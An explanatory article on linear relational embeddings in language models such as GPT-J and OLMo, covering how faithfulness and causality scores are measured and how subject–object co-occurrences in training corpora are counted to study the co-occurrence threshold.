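# Co-occurrence thresholds for linear fact representations in language models

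## Background on facts, hidden states and open training data

For some kinds of fact, a much simpler function can approximate how a language model gets from question to answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found this in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For countries and their largest cities, a single affine map (multiply by a matrix, then add a fixed vector) reproduces the model's prediction for nearly every country. For stars and their constellations, the same kind of map mostly fails, even though GPT-J usually names the right constellation.

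One answer is frequency. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, reported that such a map works reliably once a relation's pairs have appeared together often enough, on average, in the model's training text. The average number of joint appearances needed is the model's *co-occurrence threshold*. They also reported that measuring how well the map works helps to estimate how often a term occurred in the training text, which would be useful when that text is secret.

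In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025, Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps form consistently "but not exclusively" above the co-occurrence threshold. Because these maps can also form for rarer relations, inferring frequency from linearity is less reliable than inferring linearity from frequency. They also did not claim that frequency causes the maps to form. Showing that would require pretraining a large model again on altered text, which they ruled out because of the cost.

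### From a subject to an object

Developers build a language model mainly through *pretraining*. They run a very large body of text, the corpus, through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Dolma, the corpus behind one of the models discussed below, contains about 2.3 trillion words, or 3.1 trillion tokens (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024, *Dolma*), which is roughly four tokens for every three words. GPT-J's pretraining ran for 402 billion tokens, according to the model card *GPT-J 6B* from EleutherAI, an open research group.

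Developers can save copies of a model's weights during training, called *checkpoints*. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can follow how a structure develops instead of examining only the final model. Most developers publish only the last checkpoint. EleutherAI designed the Pythia models for this kind of research, and its *pythia-6.9b* page lists 154 intermediate checkpoints per model.

A *fact triple* consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). When researchers say that a model has this fact, they mean only that it assigns its highest probability to "trumpet" when given the words "Miles Davis plays the". Pretraining does not reward truth as such, and EleutherAI warns in its model card for GPT-J that the most likely next token is often not the accurate one.

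A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors using information from earlier tokens. The vector for a token after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. GPT-J has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. According to Hernandez and colleagues, by about halfway through the layers, the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" already contains much of what the model can predict about him, including his instrument and birthplace. The model decodes the last hidden state of the sentence into probabilities for the next token. The many layers between these two hidden states perform non-linear computations, in which a small change to the input can have a large or small effect depending on the rest of the sentence.

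An *affine map* is one of the simplest alternatives to this. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine because you multiply by 1.8 and add 32. For hidden states, a matrix replaces the 1.8 and a vector replaces the 32. Hernandez and colleagues fit one matrix and one vector for a whole relation, so the same pair has to map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. They call the result a *linear relational embedding* (LRE), a name borrowed from a method that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2001.

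Hernandez and colleagues estimated the matrix from the model's own derivatives on eight examples, with no separate training on the answers, and then applied it to new subjects. These choices guard against overfitting. A matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries, enough to reproduce a list of a few dozen countries and cities by brute force.

### The Relations dataset

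To find out how common such maps are, Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with about 11,000 subject–object pairs, later called the Relations dataset. They took six of the factual relations from Wikidata and the other factual ones from CounterFact, an earlier dataset for research on editing facts in models. They wrote the relations in the three non-factual categories themselves.

| Category | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J predicts correctly | Example |
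|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | person and instrument |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | verb and past tense |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit and outside colour |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation and gender |

The fourth column matters because Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps only on pairs the model already gets right. They wanted to know how GPT-J arrives at a correct answer.

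In 48% of the relations they found an LRE that recovered the objects for a majority of the subjects. That percentage counts every relation equally, although one has 994 pairs of a person and their mother and another has 19 presidents and their birth years. The opening example is also small. The dataset lists 24 countries with their largest cities, and each trial uses eight of them as worked examples, so "nearly every country" means nearly all of the remaining sixteen or so. For those, the map's top token matched GPT-J's 92% of the time. For stars and their constellations, the match rate was 41%, measured on the roughly 276 of 362 stars whose constellation GPT-J predicted correctly.

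Hernandez and colleagues also ran a second, more demanding test, which uses the map in reverse to edit a subject's hidden state and checks whether the model's answer switches to another subject's object. The edits succeeded 99% of the time for largest cities and 27% of the time for constellations. The two tests are easy to mix up. When Merullo and colleagues introduce their question, they give figures of "over 80%" and "less than 30%" for the same two relations, and the second figure fits the editing test but not the matching test.

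Linear methods also failed on companies and their chief executives. None that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched GPT-J on more than 6% of cases, although the model correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. They suspected that the dataset's 287 different executives might be too many for a model to encode linearly at a single layer. That may well explain the result for executives, but it does little to explain the failure on stars, which belong to 31 constellations, hardly more than the 24 cities that the successful map has to distinguish.

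The pattern also appears in other models. Hernandez and colleagues ranked the relations by how well each relation's map matched the model, and GPT-J's ranking correlated strongly with those for GPT-2 XL (0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.71), which come from other developers and were trained on other data. The pattern seems to depend on the relations themselves or on how people write about them. Frequency is a plausible explanation, since a star and its constellation appear on the same page far less often than a country and its biggest city, but testing it requires counting how often such pairs appear together.

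For that purpose, Merullo and colleagues kept only the factual relations. Counting joint appearances makes sense for "France" and "Paris", because a text that contains both may well state or imply the fact. It makes much less sense for a stereotype, such as that pilots are men, because a text can convey it without using the two words together. Merullo and colleagues describe 25 factual relations, while Hernandez and colleagues list 26. They also dropped the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica, which left 24.

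### Two models with public training text

Counting co-occurrences requires a training corpus that outsiders can search, and few models come with one. Merullo and colleagues used GPT-J and the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built OLMo for this sort of study. The release, described in *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), contains the weights, the training and evaluation code, the training logs, hundreds of checkpoints, the corpus, and enough information to reconstruct the order of the data and the exact contents of every training batch. A researcher can therefore take a checkpoint from early in pretraining and work out which text the model had been trained on by then. The corpus, Dolma, holds about three trillion tokens of English from more than four billion documents, and the first OLMo models trained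 on a sample of two trillion tokens. Roughly four fifths of Dolma is web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the rest is code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia.

GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled from 22 sources totalling 825 GiB of text. Its mixture is different, with 18% ordinary web pages, 14% biomedical papers from PubMed Central and 12% books from the Books3 collection. Gao and colleagues gave more weight to the sources they thought better, so one full pass over the Pile goes through English Wikipedia three times. Less is public about GPT-J's training than about OLMo's. Merullo and colleagues had no access to GPT-J's exact training batches, so they could count co-occurrences only over the whole corpus.

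The Pile has also become harder to get. Its Books3 subset contained around 191,000 copyrighted titles from a pirate site, and a Danish anti-piracy group forced it offline in July 2023, though copies had already spread (Quartz, *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*). On Hugging Face, the user monology reported in *No longer downloadable (and solution!)* that the Pile had disappeared from its original host, and offered a version without the parts that might infringe copyright. Counting co-occurrences in that version will give different numbers, possibly very different ones for a relation such as novels and their authors.

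The public web probably can't be used to estimate accurately how often a fact appears in a training corpus, because developers filter web text heavily before training. Soldaini and colleagues started with about 200 terabytes of raw text and kept 11. One early step, which selected English pages and removed repeated paragraphs, discarded 84% of the Common Crawl material. They then filtered for quality, toxic content and duplicates, and every developer chooses its own filters. A fact that appears on ten thousand web pages may appear in a corpus ten thousand times or a few hundred, and only someone with the corpus can check.

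Three models are a narrow base for a general claim, and other models with public training data exist. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the second OLMo generation, lists Pythia, Amber, DCLM, MAP Neo and SmolLM as projects that released their training data along with the weights. There are also newer and larger OLMo models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining), used OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 models with up to 32 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest model that Merullo and colleagues measured.

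### What outsiders can examine

Outsiders can test or use the frequency claim on a particular model only if its developer has released enough of it. For *open-data models* such as OLMo, GPT-J and Pythia, they can get both the weights and the pretraining corpus. A *closed-data model* has downloadable weights but an undisclosed corpus. Soldaini and colleagues placed most of the strongest open models of early 2024 in this group, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. An *API-only model*, such as GPT-4 or Claude, answers queries through its developer's interface, while the weights and hidden states stay on the developer's servers. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude did not disclose even the size of the corpus.

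The distinction between open and closed training data is a little blurry. Meta documented the training data for its first LLaMA model but did not release that data, and Falcon's developers released part of theirs. Outside researchers can't search a corpus for "Arcturus" and "Boötes" if they have only its documentation.

Testing whether frequency predicts linearity requires hidden states to measure the maps and a corpus to count the pairs, so researchers can do it only on open-data models. Estimating frequency from linearity requires only a model's weights, once someone has fitted the relationship on other models. Merullo and colleagues suggest this might show, for instance, whether a closed-data model was trained on Java code. Because outsiders have no true counts to check such estimates against, Merullo and colleagues tested the method on their two open-data families, fitting the relationship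 on one and treating the other's corpus as unknown. The method does not work on API-only models, because fitting the maps requires hidden states.

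## How the linearity of a relation is measured

Paccanaro and Hinton designed the original linear relational embedding so that a small system could learn facts. In the 2001 version, as Xia and Kalita (2025) summarise it in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, each concept is a vector of n numbers and each relation is an n-by-n matrix. The system learns from triples of subject, relation and object. Multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix should give the object's vector. Later researchers added a fixed vector after the multiplication, which makes the map affine.

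Hernandez and colleagues tested for linear relations in language models that had already learned their facts. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues later defined this kind of linearity formally in *All or None* (2024). Under their definition, a relation is linear if one matrix and one vector exactly turn the model's state for any text into its state for that text followed by the relation, at least within some part of the model's representation space. In practice, researchers test only for an approximate match, usually on a few dozen or a few hundred subjects.

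### From the model to an affine map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" after some layer in the first half of the model. Let o be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model decodes the first token of its answer. Everything the model does between the two becomes a single function:

o = F(s, c)

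Here c is the rest of the text, meaning the words "plays the" and any examples placed before them. F is highly non-linear, but a smooth function looks nearly linear close to any one point, just as a curve looks like its tangent. Around a particular subject s₀, the first-order expansion is:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of all the derivatives of F. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s changes.

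A tangent at Miles Davis need not fit Carol Jantsch, so Hernandez and colleagues computed a Jacobian Jᵢ and an offset at each of eight subjects sᵢ and averaged them:

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

For each of the eight, they put the other seven before the prompt as worked examples, so that the model was more likely to name an instrument than some other plausible word. They used eight because no more would fit on one graphics card, and scores for most relations levelled off after five. They repeated the procedure 24 times with different random sets of eight and reported the average.

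Averaging gives the right W and b if the model's computation is an affine map plus an error, and both the error and its derivative average to zero across subjects. This assumption presumably fails for some relations, and the tests on new subjects are meant to identify them.

### Why the map needs a scaling factor

The averaged matrix turns out to be too flat: it underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues attributed this to layer normalisation, a step that rescales hidden states inside the model, so that a derivative may get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. They checked by following the model's true output along the straight line between two subjects. The true change was about 2.5 times what W predicted for athletes and their sports, and about 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. Their remedy is to multiply W by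 a constant, β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearranged the formula in a way that makes the role of β easier to see. In their version, β also multiplies the Jᵢsᵢ inside b, and the map becomes:

mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

The first part is the average of the model's final states for the eight example subjects, so only the second part depends on the new subject. If the second part is too small, the first part determines the answer for every new subject.

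Suppose the shared part gives "trumpet" a score of 5 and "guitar" a score of 4. For Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, the second part subtracts 0.3 from "trumpet" and adds 0.3 to "guitar". "Trumpet" still scores higher, at 4.7 to 4.3. Multiplying the adjustments by β = 2.25 increases them to 0.675, and "guitar" then scores higher, at 4.675 to 4.325.

In GPT-J, an unscaled map does distinguish between subjects, but much less well than it could. Hernandez and colleagues tried a range of values for the scaling factor β and averaged the match rate over all their relations. With β at 0, where the output cannot depend on the subject, the map matched the model 17% of the time. At 1, which means no scaling, it matched 43% of the time. The rate peaked at 59% with β around 2 and fell to 52% at 5. Rohweder and colleagues' claim that an unscaled map returns much the same object for every subject therefore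 seems a bit strong for GPT-J.

Hernandez and colleagues used a value of 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. Xia and Kalita also used GPT-J but tested different relations, and they found that 7 worked best, so the best value clearly depends on more than the model.

### Faithfulness

The simpler of the two scores asks whether the map and the model give the same answer:

faithfulness = share of subjects for which argmax D(LRE(s)) = argmax D(F(s, c))

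D is the model's decoder head, the final step that converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The argmax picks the token with the highest score.

Hernandez and colleagues measure "faithfulness" by comparing the map's output with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, use the same term but compare the output with the correct object, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

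Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four cheaper approximations:

- decoding s directly, as if the later layers did nothing
- adding a fixed vector to s, with no matrix
- fitting a linear regression to eight examples
- applying the LRE method to the subject's initial token embedding, before any layer has processed it

The LRE matched the model best in every category of relation. The poor result for the initial embedding suggests that the subject's name alone isn't enough, and that the map uses information the early layers add about the subject. The regression probably did worse because each example gives it only one pair of vectors, while a Jacobian contains millions of derivatives.

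Scores for the same relation are fairly similar across models. On OLMo-3-7B, which is newer than the models in the threshold study, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for countries and capitals and 7.5% for people and their fathers. The GPT-J figures were 88% and 7%.

### The causality score

A map could match the model's answers without describing how the model produces them. The editing test checks for this by inverting the map to find a change to the hidden state for Miles Davis. If the map describes the model's computation, that change should make the model answer "guitar".

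Let s′ and o′ be the two hidden states for Cat Stevens. Write the LRE once for each musician and subtract. The vector b cancels, which leaves o′ − o = βW(s′ − s). Solving for the change in s gives W⁻¹(o′ − o) divided by β. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits needed to be larger than this to work well, so they dropped the division:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They then replaced s with s + Δs at that one token and that one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and checked the answer:

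causality score = share of edits for which argmax D(F(s + Δs, c)) = the first token of the new object

A two-dimensional example shows how the edit Δs is calculated and a problem with the method. Let W be a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, let o = (1, 0) and let o′ = (0, 1). Then o′ − o = (−1, 1). The inverse of W has diagonal entries 0.5 and 2, so Δs = (−0.5, 2). Both output coordinates need to change by the same magnitude, but the edit is four times as large in the second direction because W scales that direction only a quarter as much as the first.

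Now suppose the second entry of W is 0.01, and this value is only noise from averaging eight Jacobians. The edit becomes (−0.5, 100). Almost all of it goes in a direction about which the map contains no real information, and the hidden state ends up far from anything the model normally produces.

The 4,096-by-4,096 matrix for GPT-J has many directions like this. A *low-rank pseudoinverse* inverts W only along its strongest directions and sets the rest to zero. The number of directions kept is the *rank*. Keeping too few can leave the edit incomplete. In the first example, a rank of one gives Δs = (−0.5, 0), which removes the old answer without adding the new one. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits improved as the rank rose to about 256 and got worse after that. The ranks they selected for individual relations in GPT-J ranged from 17 to 243.

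Replacing s with the other subject's hidden state s′ sets a ceiling for the LRE edit, since no edit of this kind should do better. For the plotted relations, the LRE edit followed this ceiling closely across layers. Two cruder edits, which write o′ or the decoder's own vector for the new object directly into the subject's position, behaved differently, so it is unlikely that the LRE edit succeeds simply by inserting the answer into the text.

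The two scores often disagree. These are results for GPT-J from Hernandez and colleagues:

| Relation | Layer | Rank | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and largest city | 10 | 74 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country and currency | 3 | 88 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Food and country of origin | 3 | 113 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Person and university | 4 | 153 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Company and headquarters | 6 | 126 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
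| Star and constellation | 8 | 152 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company and chief executive | 6 | 173 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

For nearly every relation, the causality score is higher than the faithfulness score, because an edit only has to push the hidden state far enough in roughly the right direction for the model's later layers to produce the intended answer. Merullo and colleagues define the co-occurrence threshold by a mean causality score above 0.9. The same cutoff on faithfulness would be much harder to reach. In these GPT-J results, nine of the 26 factual relations pass 0.9 on causality, and only one, countries and their largest cities, passes it on faithfulness.

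### Choosing the layer

The measured linearity of a relation also depends on the layer from which you take s. For athletes and their sports, faithfulness in GPT-J was high from layer 7 to 17 and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that late hidden states lose information about the subject because the model is using them to predict the next word. In support of this, the collapse disappeared when they deleted the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came directly after the name.

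The causality score falls off at earlier layers than faithfulness does. An edit changes a single hidden state, but by a late layer, attention may already have passed details of the original subject to other tokens, and the edit cannot undo that. Choosing the layer by causality can therefore give a different map than choosing it by faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues found that the two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations when they chose the layer by causality, and 0.74 when they chose it by faithfulness.

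### What Merullo and colleagues changed

Merullo and colleagues changed some of the method's settings so that it would work on OLMo checkpoints from early in pretraining, when a model still gets many facts wrong.

They fitted β separately for each relation because a single value for the whole model would have put some relations at a disadvantage. This seems sensible, given how much the true slopes differed between relations in GPT-J. They chose each relation's layer by its causality score and measured faithfulness at the same layer, even where another layer would have given higher faithfulness.

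They also stopped requiring the model to answer the eight fitting examples correctly, a filter that would have given each checkpoint its own set of examples. They could then fit the map on the same eight examples at every checkpoint, so a difference in score between two checkpoints could not come from a difference in examples.

To test whether the model must answer the fitting examples correctly, the researchers fitted maps for OLMo-7B on sets of examples that the model got all right, half right or all wrong. The average scores did not differ notably. However, the researchers had to leave out relations for which the model made too few mistakes. These probably include many of the most linear relations, since causality score rises with recall accuracy in their data. The result is still plausible, because a Jacobian measures how the output responds to the subject, and that response can be regular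 even when the output is wrong.

Their main score is the causality score, because faithfulness can be misleading early in training. If an early checkpoint predicts "the" after every prompt, an LRE can match it perfectly with the vector b alone, and faithfulness will be 100% although the model has learned nothing about the relation. The causality score is harder to inflate in this way, because an edit has to change the model's answer to the object of a different subject.

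It is unclear when Merullo and colleagues count an edit as successful in their ordinary causality score. When they predict word frequencies, they add a measure called *hard causality*, which counts an edit only if the new object becomes the model's top prediction, and they contrast it with the ordinary, "soft" score. But they refer readers to Hernandez and colleagues for the implementation, and the formula there already requires the top prediction. Perhaps the soft version only requires the new object to become more likely than the old one. If so, a score of 0.9 is easier to reach in Merullo and colleagues' work than in Hernandez and colleagues', and the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

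### What the scores can miss

Both scores are based only on the first token of the object. This is often harmless, since most countries and cities have distinct first tokens. But the 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, because so many names begin with "University of". An edit meant to produce one university can be counted as a success when it produces another with the same first token, so the causality score of 0.91 for that relation is probably too high. The 962 mothers share 380 first tokens, most of them presumably first names. LLaMA's tokeniser splits years into digits, so every president's birth year began with the token "1", and Hernandez and colleagues had to exclude that relation for LLaMA. The dataset's names and answers have other weaknesses, some of which lower the scores.

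Tuning also inflates scores. Merullo and colleagues searched over layers, values of β from 0 to 5 and roughly a hundred ranks, and kept the best setting for each relation. The best of many settings will score somewhat higher than a typical one, especially with few test subjects. Rohweder and colleagues describe their own result as an in-sample estimate because they picked the layer and β from 36 combinations using the same subjects they then scored. With only sixteen or so test subjects, as for largest cities, one extra match moves the score by six points. Still, tuning can hardly explain the gap between the scores for largest cities and constellations, since Hernandez and colleagues tuned both.

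A high score also doesn't show that the map is specific to its relation. Christ and colleagues built a map for each of the 47 relations and applied every map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation. The relations that link occupations, university degrees and personality traits to a gender overlapped like this. The map for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because "hardest" and "hard" start with the same token. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country associated with this thing". If they are right, a threshold for one relation may partly reflect how often other relations with the same kind of answer appeared in the model's training data.

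A low score is also ambiguous. The model may compute the answer non-linearly, or the average of eight Jacobians may be too crude an estimate to reveal a linear map that exists. Some probes trained directly on hidden states do find linear structure where LREs find none.

### Variation across models, layers and phrasings

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested linearity without using Jacobians. They gave a model a sentence and a question about it, such as what tense it is in, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer. Then they trained a linear layer to reproduce those probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence alone. They tested language, tense, truth and subjectivity (fact or opinion) in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B.

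For Llama-3.1, agreement between this probe and the model at a middle layer was 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truth and 0.88 for subjectivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemma-2, it was only 0.62 for language. Valer and colleagues note that Gemma-2 trained mostly on English and was much worse at the task itself, so whether a relation is linear evidently depends on the model as well as the relation.

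Llama-3.1 did slightly worse at judging subjectivity than if it had always guessed the more common answer, yet the probe could largely predict its wrong answers. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding about fitting on errors. Gemma-2 gave nearly the same answer to every subjectivity question. Valer and colleagues flagged such cases with a "collapse" score, which is close to 1 when a model's answers hardly vary. Gemma-2 scored 0.91, so a match between the probe and the model on that task would mean very little. Faithfulness is unreliable at early checkpoints for the same reason.

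Language and tense were already linear in the early layers, while truth and subjectivity were most linear in the middle layers. Agreement also depended somewhat on wording. When Valer and colleagues asked the question about language in Italian or Spanish, agreement for Gemma-2 dropped by about 12.5 points on average. For Llama-3.1, only Italian lowered it, by 6.7 points. Changing the permitted answers on the truth task from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" barely affected Llama-3.1 but considerably affected Gemma-2's early layers. Hernandez and colleagues had seen less variation in GPT-J, where four ways of asking for a capital gave a faithfulness between 84% and 87%, but they varied only the English wording.

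The LRE came close to the new probe only on truth. On several other tasks it kept giving particular answers, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" when Gemma-2 had to name a language. Valer and colleagues attribute this to its approximations and its sensitivity to β. Their comparison may be a little unfair to the LRE, because it needed a different prompt and because the best β for three of the four tasks in Llama-3.1 was 5, the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have done better. These tasks also differ from facts about entities. A sentence and its tense do not form a pair that can be counted in a corpus, so the results are relevant to the measuring method but not to the co-occurrence threshold.

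### A map without the added vector

Xia and Kalita returned to a form closer to the 2001 one. They dropped both b and β and predicted the final state as Ws, where W is still the average Jacobian. They took their relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has forty categories of fifty word pairs each.

On 14 relations of *morphology*, the formation of words (society and societies, teach and teacher), the purely multiplicative map matched GPT-J 90% of the time and the full LRE matched it 95% of the time. On the other relations, which cover general knowledge and word meaning, the multiplicative map matched 40% of the time and the full LRE 61%. The pattern was similar in Llama-7b. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the multiplicative map scored 56% and the full LRE 68%. For things and their colours, the multiplicative map scored 19% and the full LRE 70%, while adding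 b to the subject's hidden state, without any matrix, scored 45%.

So the added vector b matters a lot for relations about the world and rather little for relations between word forms. It may move the state towards the right type of answer, such as a colour, with W then selecting among the candidates. This may also help explain why the relation between countries and their currencies can have a causality score of 0.98 and a faithfulness of only 0.58. Because b cancels out of the edit, a map with a good W and a poor b or β would fail the faithfulness test but still produce successful edits. Xia and Kalita did not measure causality scores, so nobody has checked this on their relations.

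## How subject–object co-occurrences are counted

The co-occurrence threshold relates the causality score to how often the subjects and objects of a relation appear together in the training text. Learning a fact presumably depends on how often the text states it. But a text can state that Miles Davis played the trumpet in many ways, and a program would have to understand sentences reliably to find them all in trillions of tokens. Merullo and colleagues instead counted how often the two terms appear in the same *sequence*, a block with a fixed number of tokens. Models process text in sequences during pretraining, and only the earlier tokens in a sequence can help a model predict the next one. If a sequence contains both "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", they count it as one mention of the fact, even if the text doesn't say that Davis played the trumpet.

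### Joint appearance as a substitute for the fact

Merullo and colleagues call this approximation "quite accurate" and cite *T-REx* by Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018), a dataset that matches facts from Wikidata with encyclopedia text. The dataset's project page, *T-REx* (2018), lists 11 million matches from 3.09 million abstracts, which contain 6.2 million sentences, or about two per abstract. If the word "trumpet" appears in two sentences about Miles Davis, it is probably there because he played it. But a training sequence is usually a few thousand tokens, or several pages, and in a text that long the word could appear for many other reasons. So the evidence for the approximation comes from much shorter texts than the ones Merullo and colleagues applied it to.

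Coincidence can produce large counts when the object is a common word. Suppose a country's name occurs in 100,000 sequences and the word "English" occurs in one of every hundred sequences. Even if the two were unrelated, they would appear together in about 1,000 sequences. The lowest threshold that Merullo and colleagues reported is only about 1,100, and they used raw counts without subtracting the number expected by chance. Coincidence matters much less for people and their mothers, because two full names rarely appear in the same sequence unless the text is about the family.

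A subject–object pair can also belong to two relations. Paris is both the capital of France and its largest city, so every sequence that contains "Paris" and "France" adds one to the count for each relation, even if the text expresses neither.

Other errors make the count too low. A sentence about "the tubist Carol Jantsch" states what she plays without containing the word "tuba", and a search for "Miles Davis" misses a page that calls him only Davis. The proxy is weakest when the subject is a description instead of a name. For example, the Relations dataset pairs the task "researching history" with "historian", but most texts that explain what a historian does will not contain the exact phrase "researching history". Merullo and colleagues warn about this example, though they find the proxy more convincing for fruit colours, since a text about brown coconuts probably contains both words.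 They analysed these commonsense relations separately from the factual ones and found a weaker link between frequency and causality for them.

Counts also depend on which written forms of a term the search includes. Merullo and colleagues searched text that had already been converted into tokens, and a word can have different tokens depending on whether it starts with a capital letter or follows a space. *Counting Clues* (2025), which counts how often medical diagnoses and related concepts appear together in web text, deals with this by searching for up to six written forms of each term and combining the results. Searching for a single form would miss some mentions, probably more for "trumpet", which is capitalized only at the start of a sentence or in a title, than for "Miles Davis".

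These errors matter mainly because their size very likely differs between relations. If a third of joint appearances stated the fact in every relation, every count would be three times too high, and the ranking of relations by frequency would stay the same. But the share should be high for people and their mothers and low for countries and their languages, so two relations with the same co-occurrence count may differ considerably in how often the training text states the fact.

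### Searching the training batches

Merullo and colleagues wrote a tool called *Batch Search* to search the training data for the 10,488 different subjects and objects in the factual relations. A *batch* is a group of sequences that a model processes before each update to its weights. The OLMo release makes it possible to rebuild every batch, so Batch Search can go through the same sequences in the same order as the training run. It records each occurrence of these terms and counts a sequence as a co-occurrence when two of them appear in it. Searching about two trillion tokens of Dolma took about a day on 900 CPUs, or roughly 26,000 tokens per second per CPU.

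Going through the batches in training order gives a count for each checkpoint. OLMo-7B had trained on 41 billion tokens by its checkpoint at 10,000 updates, so the count for France and Paris at that point is the number of times they co-occur in the first 10,000 batches. For the next checkpoint, at 25,000 updates and 104 billion tokens, you add the co-occurrences in the following 15,000 batches. Merullo and colleagues used eight checkpoints of each OLMo model, the last at about two trillion tokens, and measured a count and a causality score for every relation at each one. They could then compare a relation that was already common early in training with one that became equally common only near the end.

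Their figures for the last checkpoint of OLMo-7B don't quite agree. They list it at 409,000 updates in one place and about 550,000 in another. The earlier checkpoints imply about 4.2 million tokens per update, which would put the last one at about 1.7 trillion or 2.3 trillion tokens, not two trillion. If the counts and the weights come from slightly different points in training, the final counts could be wrong by perhaps a fifth. This error would be small compared with the differences between relations, which span several orders of magnitude.

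A document index can't directly show how often a pair had co-occurred by a given checkpoint, because it stores which documents contain each term but not when, or whether, the training run used each document. You could estimate the number by multiplying the pair's total count by the fraction of training completed. By the first checkpoint, the model had processed about 2% of two trillion tokens, so a pair with 4,000 co-occurrences in total should have had about 80, if the developers had shuffled the data well. For a pair with 20 in total, the same calculation gives 0.4, while the true number might be zero, one or two. This scaling would probably have worked tolerably for the average across a large relation, but it can't show which rare pairs the model had encountered.

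Searching the actual sequences also accounts for how developers split documents. A long document may fill several sequences. If "France" occurs only in the first and "Paris" only in the last, the model never has one name in context when it predicts the other, so Batch Search correctly does not count the pair. If three sequences from the same document each contain both names, Batch Search counts three co-occurrences, while a document index counts one.

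Short documents can instead produce false co-occurrences. Dolma's average document has roughly 700 tokens, and developers commonly pack several documents into one sequence. "France" may then come from a recipe and "Paris" from an unrelated page about Paris Hilton. If Batch Search ignores the boundary between the two documents, it counts these words as a co-occurrence.

Researchers could reduce both this error and the coincidences in long texts by counting only terms that occur close together. *Counting Clues* sets a maximum distance of 1,000 tokens for all its co-occurrence counts. Batch Search stores the position of every term, so researchers could apply the same limit without searching again. The positions would also help them study whether the way a text presents a fact affects how linear the relation becomes. Merullo and colleagues did not test this but speculate that the presentation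 has little effect.

### Whole documents for GPT-J

Merullo and colleagues did not have GPT-J's training batches, so they could not use Batch Search. Instead, they used *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD, 2023), a set of tools for counting and searching in large corpora. WIMBD keeps its corpora in Elasticsearch, a search engine whose index lists the documents that contain each word. To count a pair's co-occurrences, it looks for documents on both lists, so the subject and object can appear anywhere in the same document. The GPT-J counts also cover the entire Pile at once, so GPT-J contributes one count per relation, while each OLMo model contributes eight.

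To check whether WIMBD's document counts could replace sequence counts, Merullo and colleagues compared the two for OLMo's final checkpoint. The counts had a correlation of 0.99, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94. The researchers describe the counts as extremely close and say WIMBD's are somewhat higher because many documents are longer than a training sequence.

The plotted counts run from 0 to about 15, which only makes sense if they are logarithms. On logarithmic axes, a slope of 0.94 means that the percentage gap between document and sequence counts widens as pairs become more common. A constant 6% difference would shift the line down and leave its slope at 1. If the line passes through the origin, a document count of 100 corresponds to a sequence count of about 76, and a document count of 10,000 to about 5,750. Merullo and colleagues report the slope but not the intercept,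 so the real differences could be smaller or larger. Differences this large are compatible with a correlation of 0.99, because errors of 30% or 40% hardly lower the correlation over such a wide range of frequencies.

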